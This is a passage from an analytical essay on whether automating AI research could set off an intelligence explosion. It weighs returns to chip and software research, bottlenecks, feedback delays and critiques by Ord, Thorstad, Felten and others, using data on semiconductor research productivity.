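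This comparison is loose. Anthropic is one company, and it measured a share of work done under supervision, which may not correspond to a share of tasks in the model. Its report also covers AI research, while the strongest term in the condition is for chip research.

### Paying for more chips

Two of the four terms depend on the wider economy growing and buying more chips. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give reasons to expect both to happen slowly. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment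 in the past three years.

Slow economic growth would raise the thresholds only slightly. Leaving out both economic terms raises the threshold for equal automation only from 13 to 17 percent, because the feedback through hardware research needs only a steady chip budget.

More chips could also arrive without faster growth in the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in such a model can mean the revenue of a single AI company. Better AI brings in revenue, which the company spends on chips to train better AI. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if AI did no research. Without outside money, that would require revenue to grow at least in proportion to the computing power the company bought for training.

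The evidence suggests that AI companies' revenue has grown more slowly than the computing power used to train notable models. Revenue has typically tripled each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. The comparison is crude, because the two figures cover different periods and better software also helped to raise revenue. But it fits with how AI companies have paid for their growth, which is mostly with investors' money. Investors can speed up the loop between revenue and computing power for a while by paying in advance, but only as long as they expect the revenue to follow.

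### When human tasks hold AI back

The most questionable assumption behind the 13 percent threshold concerns the other 87 percent of tasks. Davidson and colleagues follow an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which more work on one task can always make up for less work on another. They multiply the contributions of all the tasks together, after raising each to a power equal to its weight. Suppose that AI does 13 percent of the tasks and the number of AI workers grows a millionfold. Total output then rises by a factor of

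1,000,000^0.13 ≈ 6,

even though people do all the other tasks no faster than before.

At the opposite extreme, every product needs a fixed amount of each task. AI workers can then free people from at most 13 percent of the work, however many AI workers there are. If those people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/0.87, or about 15 percent. There is no explosion, because additional AI workers soon have nothing useful to do.

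Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and also analyze a version of the model that includes them. As AI workers become abundant, each additional one adds less to output, because the tasks that people still do limit the total. The shares f in the condition then no longer measure AI's contribution well, and the feedback weakens as AI grows. Automating another task strengthens the feedback, because it removes a bottleneck and gives the existing AI workers more to do. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

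This answers the objection that bottlenecks make an explosion impossible, but it makes the 13 percent figure much less informative. With bottlenecks, AI has to keep taking over more tasks, including those that have been hardest to automate, rather than pass a threshold once. The jump from 1 to 26 percent at Anthropic shows that automation can spread quickly in one field, but the first tasks may have been the easiest. Davidson and colleagues describe their result as "a statement about possibility", and this evidence supports that description.

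### The six-year simulation

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that produces unlimited growth within six years, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors. With the returns used above, the sum of the four terms is

0.05 + 1 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.53 = 1.33.

Software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum, enough for steady exponential growth but not for acceleration. The other 0.33 raises the sum above that threshold, and three-quarters of it comes from hardware research. If rH were 1 instead of 5, the sum would be 1.13, still above the threshold but much closer to it. The software estimate matters even more because AI does all of the software research. If rS were below about 0.67, the sum would be less than 1 even with rH at 5.

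More automation in other sectors could make up for weak returns in software. If returns in software (rS) are 0.4, AI would need to do about 9 percent of the tasks in those sectors if returns in hardware (rH) are 5, or about 24 percent if they are 1.

The six-year result also depends on three favorable assumptions: tasks that only people can do cause no bottlenecks at first, investment rates are unrealistic, and new chips come into use without waiting for factories. The last assumption is particularly important because all the acceleration in this example comes from the 0.33 that runs through chips and the economy. These slower loops would therefore set the pace, as the delayed neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. If a new chip factory took three years to build, six years would allow only two rounds of construction.

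Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much such delays can change. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that most recent models use continuous equations, in which every improvement speeds up research immediately. Take the equation dA/dt = A², where A measures how efficient AI is. Starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose that AI has to wait a full unit of time before it can use each improvement, and that each step adds A². The values of A are then

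1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

No rate of improvement can produce infinity in a finite time if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time. Ord proves that the improvements must add up to an unlimited amount, and the trips must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Trips that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not shorten quickly enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If each trip takes half as long as the last, A reaches infinity in a finite time even if every trip adds the same amount to it.

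Ord doubts that real loops could keep shrinking like this. An AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months to develop, and replacing the extreme ultraviolet light that chip makers use to print their finest circuits could take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI was shortening the loops, become exponential at a faster rate than before once the loops could not get much shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

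Forethought is more optimistic about the delays. It argues that AI would automate the fastest parts of the work first and could then use its new abilities to shorten the slower ones. The two views are partly compatible, since delays could shrink a lot without approaching zero. But Ord's argument is a good reason not to treat the six years as a forecast, because the simulation would stop being realistic before growth became infinite, and factory delays could postpone even the earlier part of the acceleration.

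Ord does not conclude that the process would be safe or slow. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have at the old pace.

He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will head toward infinity, because the outcome depends on returns at levels AI has not yet reached. The thresholds use a single value of rH, taken from decades in which the chip industry kept finding new ways to shrink transistors. If future improvements are harder to find than that record implies, AI will have to take over a larger share of the work before growth becomes explosive.

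## The view that rising difficulty prevents an explosion

Some skeptics expect AI progress to stay gradual even if AI does most or all of the research. They argue that good ideas run out, that extra thinking achieves less and less, and that some essential work will hold back everything else. They often combine these arguments, but each rests on different evidence.

### Good ideas get harder to find

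In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Sustaining Moore's Law also took more and more research.

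AIs doing research would avoid one cause of this decline, which is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. AI can absorb a large body of knowledge easily. But Thorstad argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones also compare research to fishing in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

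Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a different reason for rising difficulty, which they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. The brain is an extreme case because evolution refined each of its structures separately, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, quotes their main passage. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* explains how this argument led Allen to doubt Kurzweil's date of 2045. Developers would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three were progressing too slowly.

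AI Impacts found that Allen gave too little evidence about the pace of progress to support this conclusion. The third route has since gone much better than he expected. Developers built language models without a detailed understanding of the brain, and those models already do part of the research at AI companies. The complexity brake could still slow later improvements. If it does, software progress should slow even as AI adds greatly to the research effort. Continued acceleration under those conditions would refute the idea of a complexity brake.

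Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion, because rapid growth so often levels off. For example, a 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. He also criticizes Chalmers for relying on the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers had suggested that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Thorstad doubts that this difference was small and argues that, even if it was, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available.

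These are good reasons not to extrapolate acceleration indefinitely, but diminishing returns alone don't prevent acceleration. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement, but the number of researchers compounds too. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, the eleventh takes about 30 times as much as the first, but by then the same chips can run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers.

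The argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that returns to research, r, are below 1. A reliable measurement of r above 1 for AI software would refute it for the software loop. Current estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the premise could well be true. But the chip industry, which Thorstad treats as a prime example of declining research productivity, got about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research.

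Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's use of Moore's Law in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant human effort would double an AI's capability every 18 months. Once the AI did the work itself, its capability would grow a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approach infinity at 18. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort behind Moore's Law was far from constant. By 2014, each doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

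Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed to add one unit of capability, so the 18-fold rise in the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip does not show that chips became harder to improve in his sense. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors about three million times, so the research needed to add each further transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's conclusion follows only if a machine's intelligence grows much more slowly than its hardware, and he argues that it does. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, then adding that amount did take 18 times as much research by the end of the period.

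### Logarithmic returns to thinking

Yudkowsky described the strongest version of this claim as the case for a "fizzle", although he rejects it. Many problems in computer science require a search through an enormous number of possibilities. If a game offers 30 choices at every turn, looking one turn further ahead means considering 30 times as many positions. Exponentially more computing power then brings only a linear gain in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains about log(w), and reinvesting each gain produces the series

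log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), …

With w at 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, the first three values are

10, 10.01402, 10.01404.

Reinvesting the first gain improves the result by only 0.14 percent, and the next round adds almost nothing. Starting with a thousand times as much work would only double the gain, from 10 to 20.

The series stalls this quickly partly because the initial work happens only once. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing in 2018 on CITP, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considered an AI that works on itself continuously. If I is its intelligence, and the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence,

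dI/dt = log(I),

then after a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log(T). Progress never stops, but it is barely faster than linear. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, intelligence increases by a factor of about 2.2.

Felten's evidence came from chess. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Felten thought it very plausible that the design of machines would show the same diminishing returns, but did not claim to know.

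However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. If draws are ignored, a lead of 100 Elo points gives odds of winning of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 1,000 points gives odds of about 300 to 1. The same chess record is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much faster a better AI could do research, which determines the strength of the feedback.

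The argument has to apply to the number of AI researchers as well as their quality. Twice as many chips can run twice as many researchers, even if the same chips would make a single AI only slightly more intelligent. In the fizzle scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy, because the easy discoveries are gone. Yudkowsky wrote that AI would then not be worth its cost as a replacement for most skilled workers, and Intel would stop building new factories because faster chips accomplished little more than older ones.

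Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so companies clearly don't regard additional computing power as nearly worthless. This is only indirect evidence about research, since they might be paying for AI that does ordinary work well. Yudkowsky's own counterexample was human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it relies on a small sample of ancestral species.

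A more direct test would be to repeatedly increase the AI labor on the same kind of research tenfold. If returns are logarithmic, each increase would add the same amount to the pace of progress. If each increase instead multiplied the pace by a similar factor, the premise would be false, at least over the range tested. Progress might still not accelerate, because the factor could be too small to offset rising difficulty.

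### Moore's Law as a precedent

Felten also objected that exponential growth is not an explosion, an argument that does not depend on logarithmic returns. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but its owner never becomes suddenly and unimaginably rich. He considered Moore's Law the best precedent for much faster growth. He used the version in which computing capacity doubles every 18 months in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which gives 33 doublings in about fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase. This changed people's lives a great deal, but gradually. Each doubling could help with medical research, such as finding drugs or evaluating treatments, but health improved far more slowly than computers.

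He also doubted that machine intelligence could grow faster than exponentially, because almost nothing in nature or human society does. A commenter pointed out that the human population had grown that way for most of its history. Its growth rate rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, and eventually 1 percent.

The main problem with Moore's Law as a precedent is that the engineers who improved the chips did not themselves become faster, an objection Yudkowsky raised against Kurzweil's chart. Growth that was exponential with a growing human workforce could therefore still accelerate once their work is automated.

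Felten's view would gain much more support if AI did nearly all AI research for several years and progress still failed to accelerate. Sustained acceleration in progress without growth in outside inputs would refute it. Neither outcome would affect his point that enormous gains in computing have had only gradual effects on the rest of life. Economists explain those gradual effects by pointing to the work computers do not do.

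### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which every product depends on many tasks, and in which doing more of one task cannot easily make up for doing less of another. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a simple version of the equation is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, output is limited by the scarcest task. Even with an infinite amount of every other task, total output can be no larger than the amount of that one.

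The simplest example is a research project whose steps have to happen one after another. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If we can eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't reduce the rest, the algorithm becomes only ten times as fast.

| Share of the original time that AI can shorten | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 1,000 times as fast | With unlimited AI speed |
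|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 100% | 10× | 1,000× | No limit |

Automating 99 percent of a laboratory's work instead of 90 percent makes little difference to its speed when AI is slow, but a large difference when AI is fast. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work without speeding up much, then speed up considerably when it automated the last few tasks.

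Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can keep approaching full automation without exploding. If it automates a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, it can grow at a steady exponential rate indefinitely. In their example, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks left to them are essential and scarce. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires AI to take over every task. Even that might not be enough if some essential task can't improve much. For example, Carnot's theorem limits the efficiency of power plants.

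Like Hanson, Aghion and colleagues treat Moore's Law as a cautionary tale, because economic growth has not accelerated even though computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since World War II. Charles Jones similarly notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

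Jones and Tonetti looked for weak links in data on the American economy. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the private sector's later productivity growth would not have happened, even if the existing machines had kept improving at the same rate. Better machines helped mainly when businesses could use them for more tasks. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

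Their forecasts suggest that an explosion would be long delayed but not permanently prevented. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate like the computer industry, growth becomes infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that this faster case has growth of 13 percent in 2040. It predicts at least 30 percent by then, because general-purpose AI would automate the remaining tasks sooner.

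For AI research, the argument depends on the empirical premises that the tasks are hard to substitute for one another and that at least one essential task resists both automation and improvement. Data on the whole economy cannot establish either premise, because AI research involves much less physical work. Suppose people kept doing the steps that once took 10 percent of a project's time, and did them no faster. If projects finished 50 times as fast with equally good results, those steps could not have been essential. The second premise could also prove false if AI took over the last steps, though computing power for experiments might then limit the pace of research.

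### Fast AI and slow organizations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of the case for rapid AI progress than older skeptics did. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), while accepting that such "normal" technologies can transform society.

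Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. The researchers don't regard such delays as fixed, and they ask whether regulators could safely speed up testing, for instance by allowing more of it in computer simulations.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current tests show how close AI is to automating its own research. Most of these tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and their doubt would be refuted if agents started producing research that expert reviewers accept.

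Failing this test would not rule out a large speedup. AI could make human researchers much faster without being able to write a good paper alone. Some important AI research is also easy to check. For example, a test can show whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computation.

The claim about organizations is also compatible with an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers to change. Slow adoption elsewhere would be a bigger obstacle to building more chip factories, because AI companies eventually need revenue to pay for the chips. Adoption does look slow so far, judging by the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Kapoor and colleagues would be wrong about what sets the pace if employers and public agencies began to reorganize their work within months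 of each major advance in AI.

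## What the history of chip research shows about returns to research effort

Thorstad points out that doubling transistor counts came to need 18 times as much research, and Forethought points out that computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research. Both are describing largely the same history. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and two colleagues (2020), is the standard account of it, and compares the growth of transistor counts between 1971 and 2014 with the growth of chip research. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion cite how much the research grew, and people who take an explosion seriously reply that the chips improved far more. Both sides have the numbers right, but they disagree about what the numbers imply once AI does the research.

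### Measuring research effort

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a field needs twice as many people to keep growing at the same rate, its research productivity has halved. For chips, they assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout the period, which is growth of 35 percent a year. (This is a continuous rate. From one year to the next, the count rises by about 41 percent.)

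Nobody has a count of the world's chip researchers over four decades, so the economists used research spending instead. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the average income of American men with college degrees to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Dividing by wages matters because a laboratory whose budget and salaries both double can't hire anyone extra. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided companies pay them less, and it counts spending on laboratory equipment as the number of people the same money could have hired.

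By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Transistor counts grew no faster in 2014 than in 1971, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

### From an 18-fold rise to returns of 5

In the equation used earlier, a technology at level S with research effort E grows at the rate E × S^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology. The chip data therefore give

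β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2,

r = 1/β ≈ 5,

k = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15,

where k is the amount of research each doubling takes, relative to the doubling before. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Transistor counts doubled 21.5 times in 43 years, while an 18-fold increase in research is 4.2 doublings, and 21.5 / 4.2 is about 5. Each doubling took only 15 percent more research than the last, but 15 percent compounds to about 19-fold over 21 doublings.

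The value of 5 for hardware research in the automation thresholds comes from this ratio, and Carl Shulman has argued from it too. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that he had made an early version of the calculation about ten years before, mainly with data from Intel and other large chip makers. He argues that if the industry had used its millionfold gain in computing to run artificial engineers, it could easily have met an 18-fold rise in the demand for engineers.

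The steep fall in chip research productivity, the figure skeptics usually quote, came from the fast improvement of chips rather than from steeply diminishing returns. Research productivity falls at a rate of β times the growth rate of the technology, where a higher β means that returns diminish more steeply. It fell 6.8 percent a year in chips and 5.3 percent a year in the American economy as a whole, yet β was 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the economy and between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat. Bloom and colleagues think companies put so much research into chips because demand for them was growing so fast, and that the extra research pushed research productivity down.

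The r of 5 for chips can't be assumed to hold for other technologies, because chips are close to the best case among those in the study. The same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the whole economy.

### Whether ideas really got harder to find

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to the word "harder" in response to an early draft, which put the rise in research at 25-fold. He counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The industry was therefore using 25 times as many researchers to make an improvement 32 million times as large in absolute terms, which didn't surprise him. He saw no reason to treat exponential growth as the natural default. His figures imply almost the same returns, with an r of 5.4 and a k of 1.14.

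*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, developed the point. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Both assumptions fit the growth in transistor counts. Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit, and wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

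For an intelligence explosion, the choice of unit makes no difference, because the definition of an idea does not affect whether r is above 1. How research is measured does matter, and the estimates vary more with that choice. Three-quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8 percent were by 2010, so Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of excluding research that had little to do with packing transistors onto chips. The table shows what each implies for r and k, and how long all the doublings in the speed-up argument would then take.

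| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r | k | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by the share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.2 | 1.10 | 40 months |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 11-fold | 6.2 | 1.12 | 41 months |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 | 1.15 | 42 months |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 26-fold | 4.6 | 1.16 | 43 months |
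| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.6 | 1.31 | 52 months |

The Intel row is the least informative. Intel was a new company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects Intel's own growth.

Guzey and colleagues thought the true rise could be smaller than any of these. They started from the 8-fold estimate and halved it because semiconductors had found many other uses, such as solar cells and sensors. They then supposed that the most gifted engineers had left for software, which could have cut the ideas per researcher to a quarter, and that large old companies had become half as good at turning ideas into products. Together, these adjustments implied that chips had become twice as easy to improve. The group offered this to show that the estimate is fragile, and considered it extremely unlikely that the difficulty had stayed constant. Bloom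 and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's Law in 1975 and in 2005.

The blog Nintil raised a similar possibility, that some companies had become worse at research while the ideas remained available. Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its spending only 2.4-fold. But AMD's desktop processors then improved about sixfold on one speed test by 2020, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. This comparison makes AMD's research look more productive than it was, because AMD had started far behind and could learn from Intel's work.

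These corrections all strengthen the case for an explosion. If effective research grew less than 18-fold, the industry got the same three-millionfold gain in transistors from less research, and r is above 5. A critic who rejects the claim that ideas are getting harder to find must also give up the best-known evidence against an explosion.

### The 42 months

The 42-month total for the main estimate comes from putting k = 1.15 into the speed-up formula, 18/(1 − k/2). If chips never got harder to improve, the total would be 36 months. Using the two-year doublings in the data instead of 18-month ones raises the 42-month total to 56 months.

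The formula shows how little the measured rise in difficulty would slow progress if Yudkowsky's four assumptions were all true. Those assumptions include robots that speed up in step with the chips and chips that never reach a physical limit, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

Physical waiting would slow progress much more than the rising difficulty of improving chips. If each doubling includes a fixed six-month wait, a thousandfold improvement takes 88 months, 60 of them spent waiting. It would still take 84 months if chips never got harder to improve. People who doubt an intelligence explosion because of chip history would therefore have a stronger argument if they focused on how long it takes to build and test things than if they cited the 18-fold rise in research effort.

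### What else improved the chips

The ratio of 5 is calculated as if the industry's research spending produced all the progress, but chip makers also drew on materials science, better design software and faster computers, none of which appear in their own research budgets. Bloom and colleagues note that outside help would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain why productivity fell. But the same help makes r look higher than it is, because an AI that only replaced the industry's researchers would not produce the outside progress.

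The size of the overestimate depends on how much outside progress helped. For r to fall to 2.5, effort would have to have grown about 350-fold instead of 18-fold, so outside progress would have to have made each researcher about 19 times as productive over 43 years. That seems possible. For r to fall to 1, effort would have to have grown as fast as transistor counts, about three-millionfold, and each researcher would have to have become some 165,000 times as productive. Some object that engineers had ever better tools, but those tools would need to have raised productivity by that much for k to reach 2. Hidden inputs could easily halve the estimate, but they are unlikely to take it below the threshold on their own.

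The effect of rising demand is harder to separate from the effect of research. Demand funded both research and new factories, and it gave companies more practice as they made more chips. If much of the progress came from that practice, more thinking with the same factories would achieve less than the ratio suggests.

### Wright's Law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls as a power of the total number ever made. If Q is cumulative production and c and w are constants,

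cost = c × Q^(−w).

Under Wright's Law with w at 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared this with a generalized Moore's Law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time. The two laws are indistinguishable when production grows exponentially, because if cumulative production Q grows at a rate g, the cost under Wright's Law falls at the steady rate w × g. In the paper's data, production and costs had followed exponentials so closely that both laws predicted costs about equally well.

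Research spending on chips also grew roughly exponentially, so it could explain the progress too. Because time, production and research all rose together, we cannot tell from the history of chips which of them drove the improvement. If AI automated chip research, research would no longer rise in step with the other two. Suppose AI did a hundred times as much chip research while factories made chips at the old rate. Progress would speed up greatly if research drives it, but not at all if Wright's Law is literally true, since cumulative production would grow no faster than before.

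The AI boom is a weak test in the opposite direction. Production of AI chips has surged, yet their price-performance has improved since 2023 at about its average rate since 2016. A strong version of Wright's Law might have predicted an acceleration. But AI chips are made in the same factories as other chips, and the total output of those factories grew much less. A new manufacturing process also takes years to develop, so any effect of the boom may not be visible yet.

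Wright's Law probably shouldn't be taken literally either. Factories improve as they make more chips partly because engineers study the output, and AI engineers could study the same output more thoroughly. To the extent that the law does hold, it moves the feedback from the chip technology loop to the chip production loop. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

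### Growth in effort far outside the record

Chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold. In the 42-month series, the research workforce grows in step with the chips, so it grows 18-fold in just over three years. A company with a large stock of idle computing power might increase the workforce a hundredfold overnight. The history of chip research includes nothing similar, and researchers are most likely to get in each other's way when their numbers rise suddenly by a large amount.

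Bloom and colleagues checked how much duplication would matter by assuming that output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so that twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as many ideas. β then falls to 0.15, because some of what looked like rising difficulty was crowding. The ratio of growth rates stays at 5, and progress would still accelerate. The pace depends on how AI uses the better chips:

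- If companies run more copies, the copies duplicate some of each other's work, and all the doublings take 53 months.
- If each AI thinks faster instead, there is no extra duplication, and they take 40 months.

This supports Yudkowsky's argument that faster minds could do more than extra copies, although the difference is modest with these numbers.

A power of 3/4 may still be too high for a sudden increase in researchers, because Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research expands within a year than when it grows gradually. A hundred times as many researchers would at first make progress 32 times as fast with a power of 3/4, but only 4 times as fast with the value of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for software. We can't tell from the chip record which value is closer, because the industry never expanded its research so much so quickly.

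### Adjusting the estimate for AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from an r of about 5 and change it three times. The starting figure is based on computations per dollar, so it also counts chips becoming cheaper and using less electricity.

They first adjust for AI supplying only the thinking. If human thought is 60 percent of the inputs to chip research and the rest is equipment and materials, doubling the thought alone achieves 60 percent as much as doubling all the inputs, and r falls to about 3. This assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a lack of equipment. If it can't, r should fall further.

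They then raise r to about 6, because better chips let a company train a more capable model as well as run more copies. For this adjustment, they use the low end of Davidson's estimate that doubling the size of a training run produces one to two doublings in what a model achieves per computation.

Finally, Davidson and colleagues lower r to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. This last number is a judgment. They say experts' warnings about the limits of current chip technology justify a further reduction, but they don't say how large it should be. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

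Of these adjustments, the increase from 3 to 6 affects the result most. Without it, the same steps give 2, before any further reduction for physical limits.

### Estimates from slower generations

The average for 1971 to 2014 includes decades when shrinking transistors was much easier than it is now. Nintil repeated the calculation for 1995 to 2015, counting only TSMC and equipment suppliers. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, so its research is a purer measure of the effort to fit more transistors into a given space. Spending rose 15-fold and the effective number of researchers rose 8.1-fold, or 10.5 percent a year. If transistor counts kept doubling every two years, r was about 3.3. (Nintil compounds the 35 percent annually and gets a 404-fold increase in transistors, which would make r about 2.9.) In 1995 TSMC was still fairly small and catching up with the leaders, so its spending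 probably grew faster than the difficulty of the work.

Shulman also thought in 2023 that the ratio was "a bit lower now", but that it had fallen less than people might expect because research inputs had been growing more slowly too.

Since then, the estimate of r has come to depend more on which output is measured than on which companies are included. Shulman described the data as a millionfold gain in computing operations per dollar, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip, and the two no longer grow at the same rate. The next table divides recent growth rates in output by the two estimates of how fast research effort grew, assuming that effort is still growing at one of those rates. If the AI boom has raised research spending faster than that, r is lower than the table shows.

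| Measure of progress | Growth per year (continuous) | r if effort grows 6.8% a year | r if effort grows 10.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips, since 2023 | 40% | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Transistors per Nvidia AI chip, 2020–2026 | 30% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Transistors per piece of silicon in those chips | 17% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Peak clock rate of desktop processors, since 2004 | 2% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

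The last row understates the engineers' progress, because they had turned to parallel chips, but it is a reason for caution in applying the chip record to minds that think faster and faster. The returns are much better for running more copies of them.

Price-performance is the most relevant measure for that purpose, and it still gives a high r. But some of the recent gain came from designing chips around the arithmetic AI uses, and designers can make that kind of change only so many times. Transistors per piece of silicon, a measure closer to what Moore's Law originally described, gives an r of 1.7, assuming the faster growth in research effort. If AI supplies only the 60 percent of chip research that is thinking, r falls to 1.0, which is the threshold. Counting the benefit of larger training runs would double it to 2. So on the least favorable reading of recent chips, the chip technology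 loop could accelerate by itself only if more computing power makes an AI a better researcher.

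## Whether more computing power makes better minds

Better chips let a company run more AI researchers, and they may also let it develop better ones. Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing power. It could use the increase to:

- run ten times as many copies of its AI;
- run each copy faster, as far as its computations can proceed in parallel;
- train a larger model, or train a model on more data;
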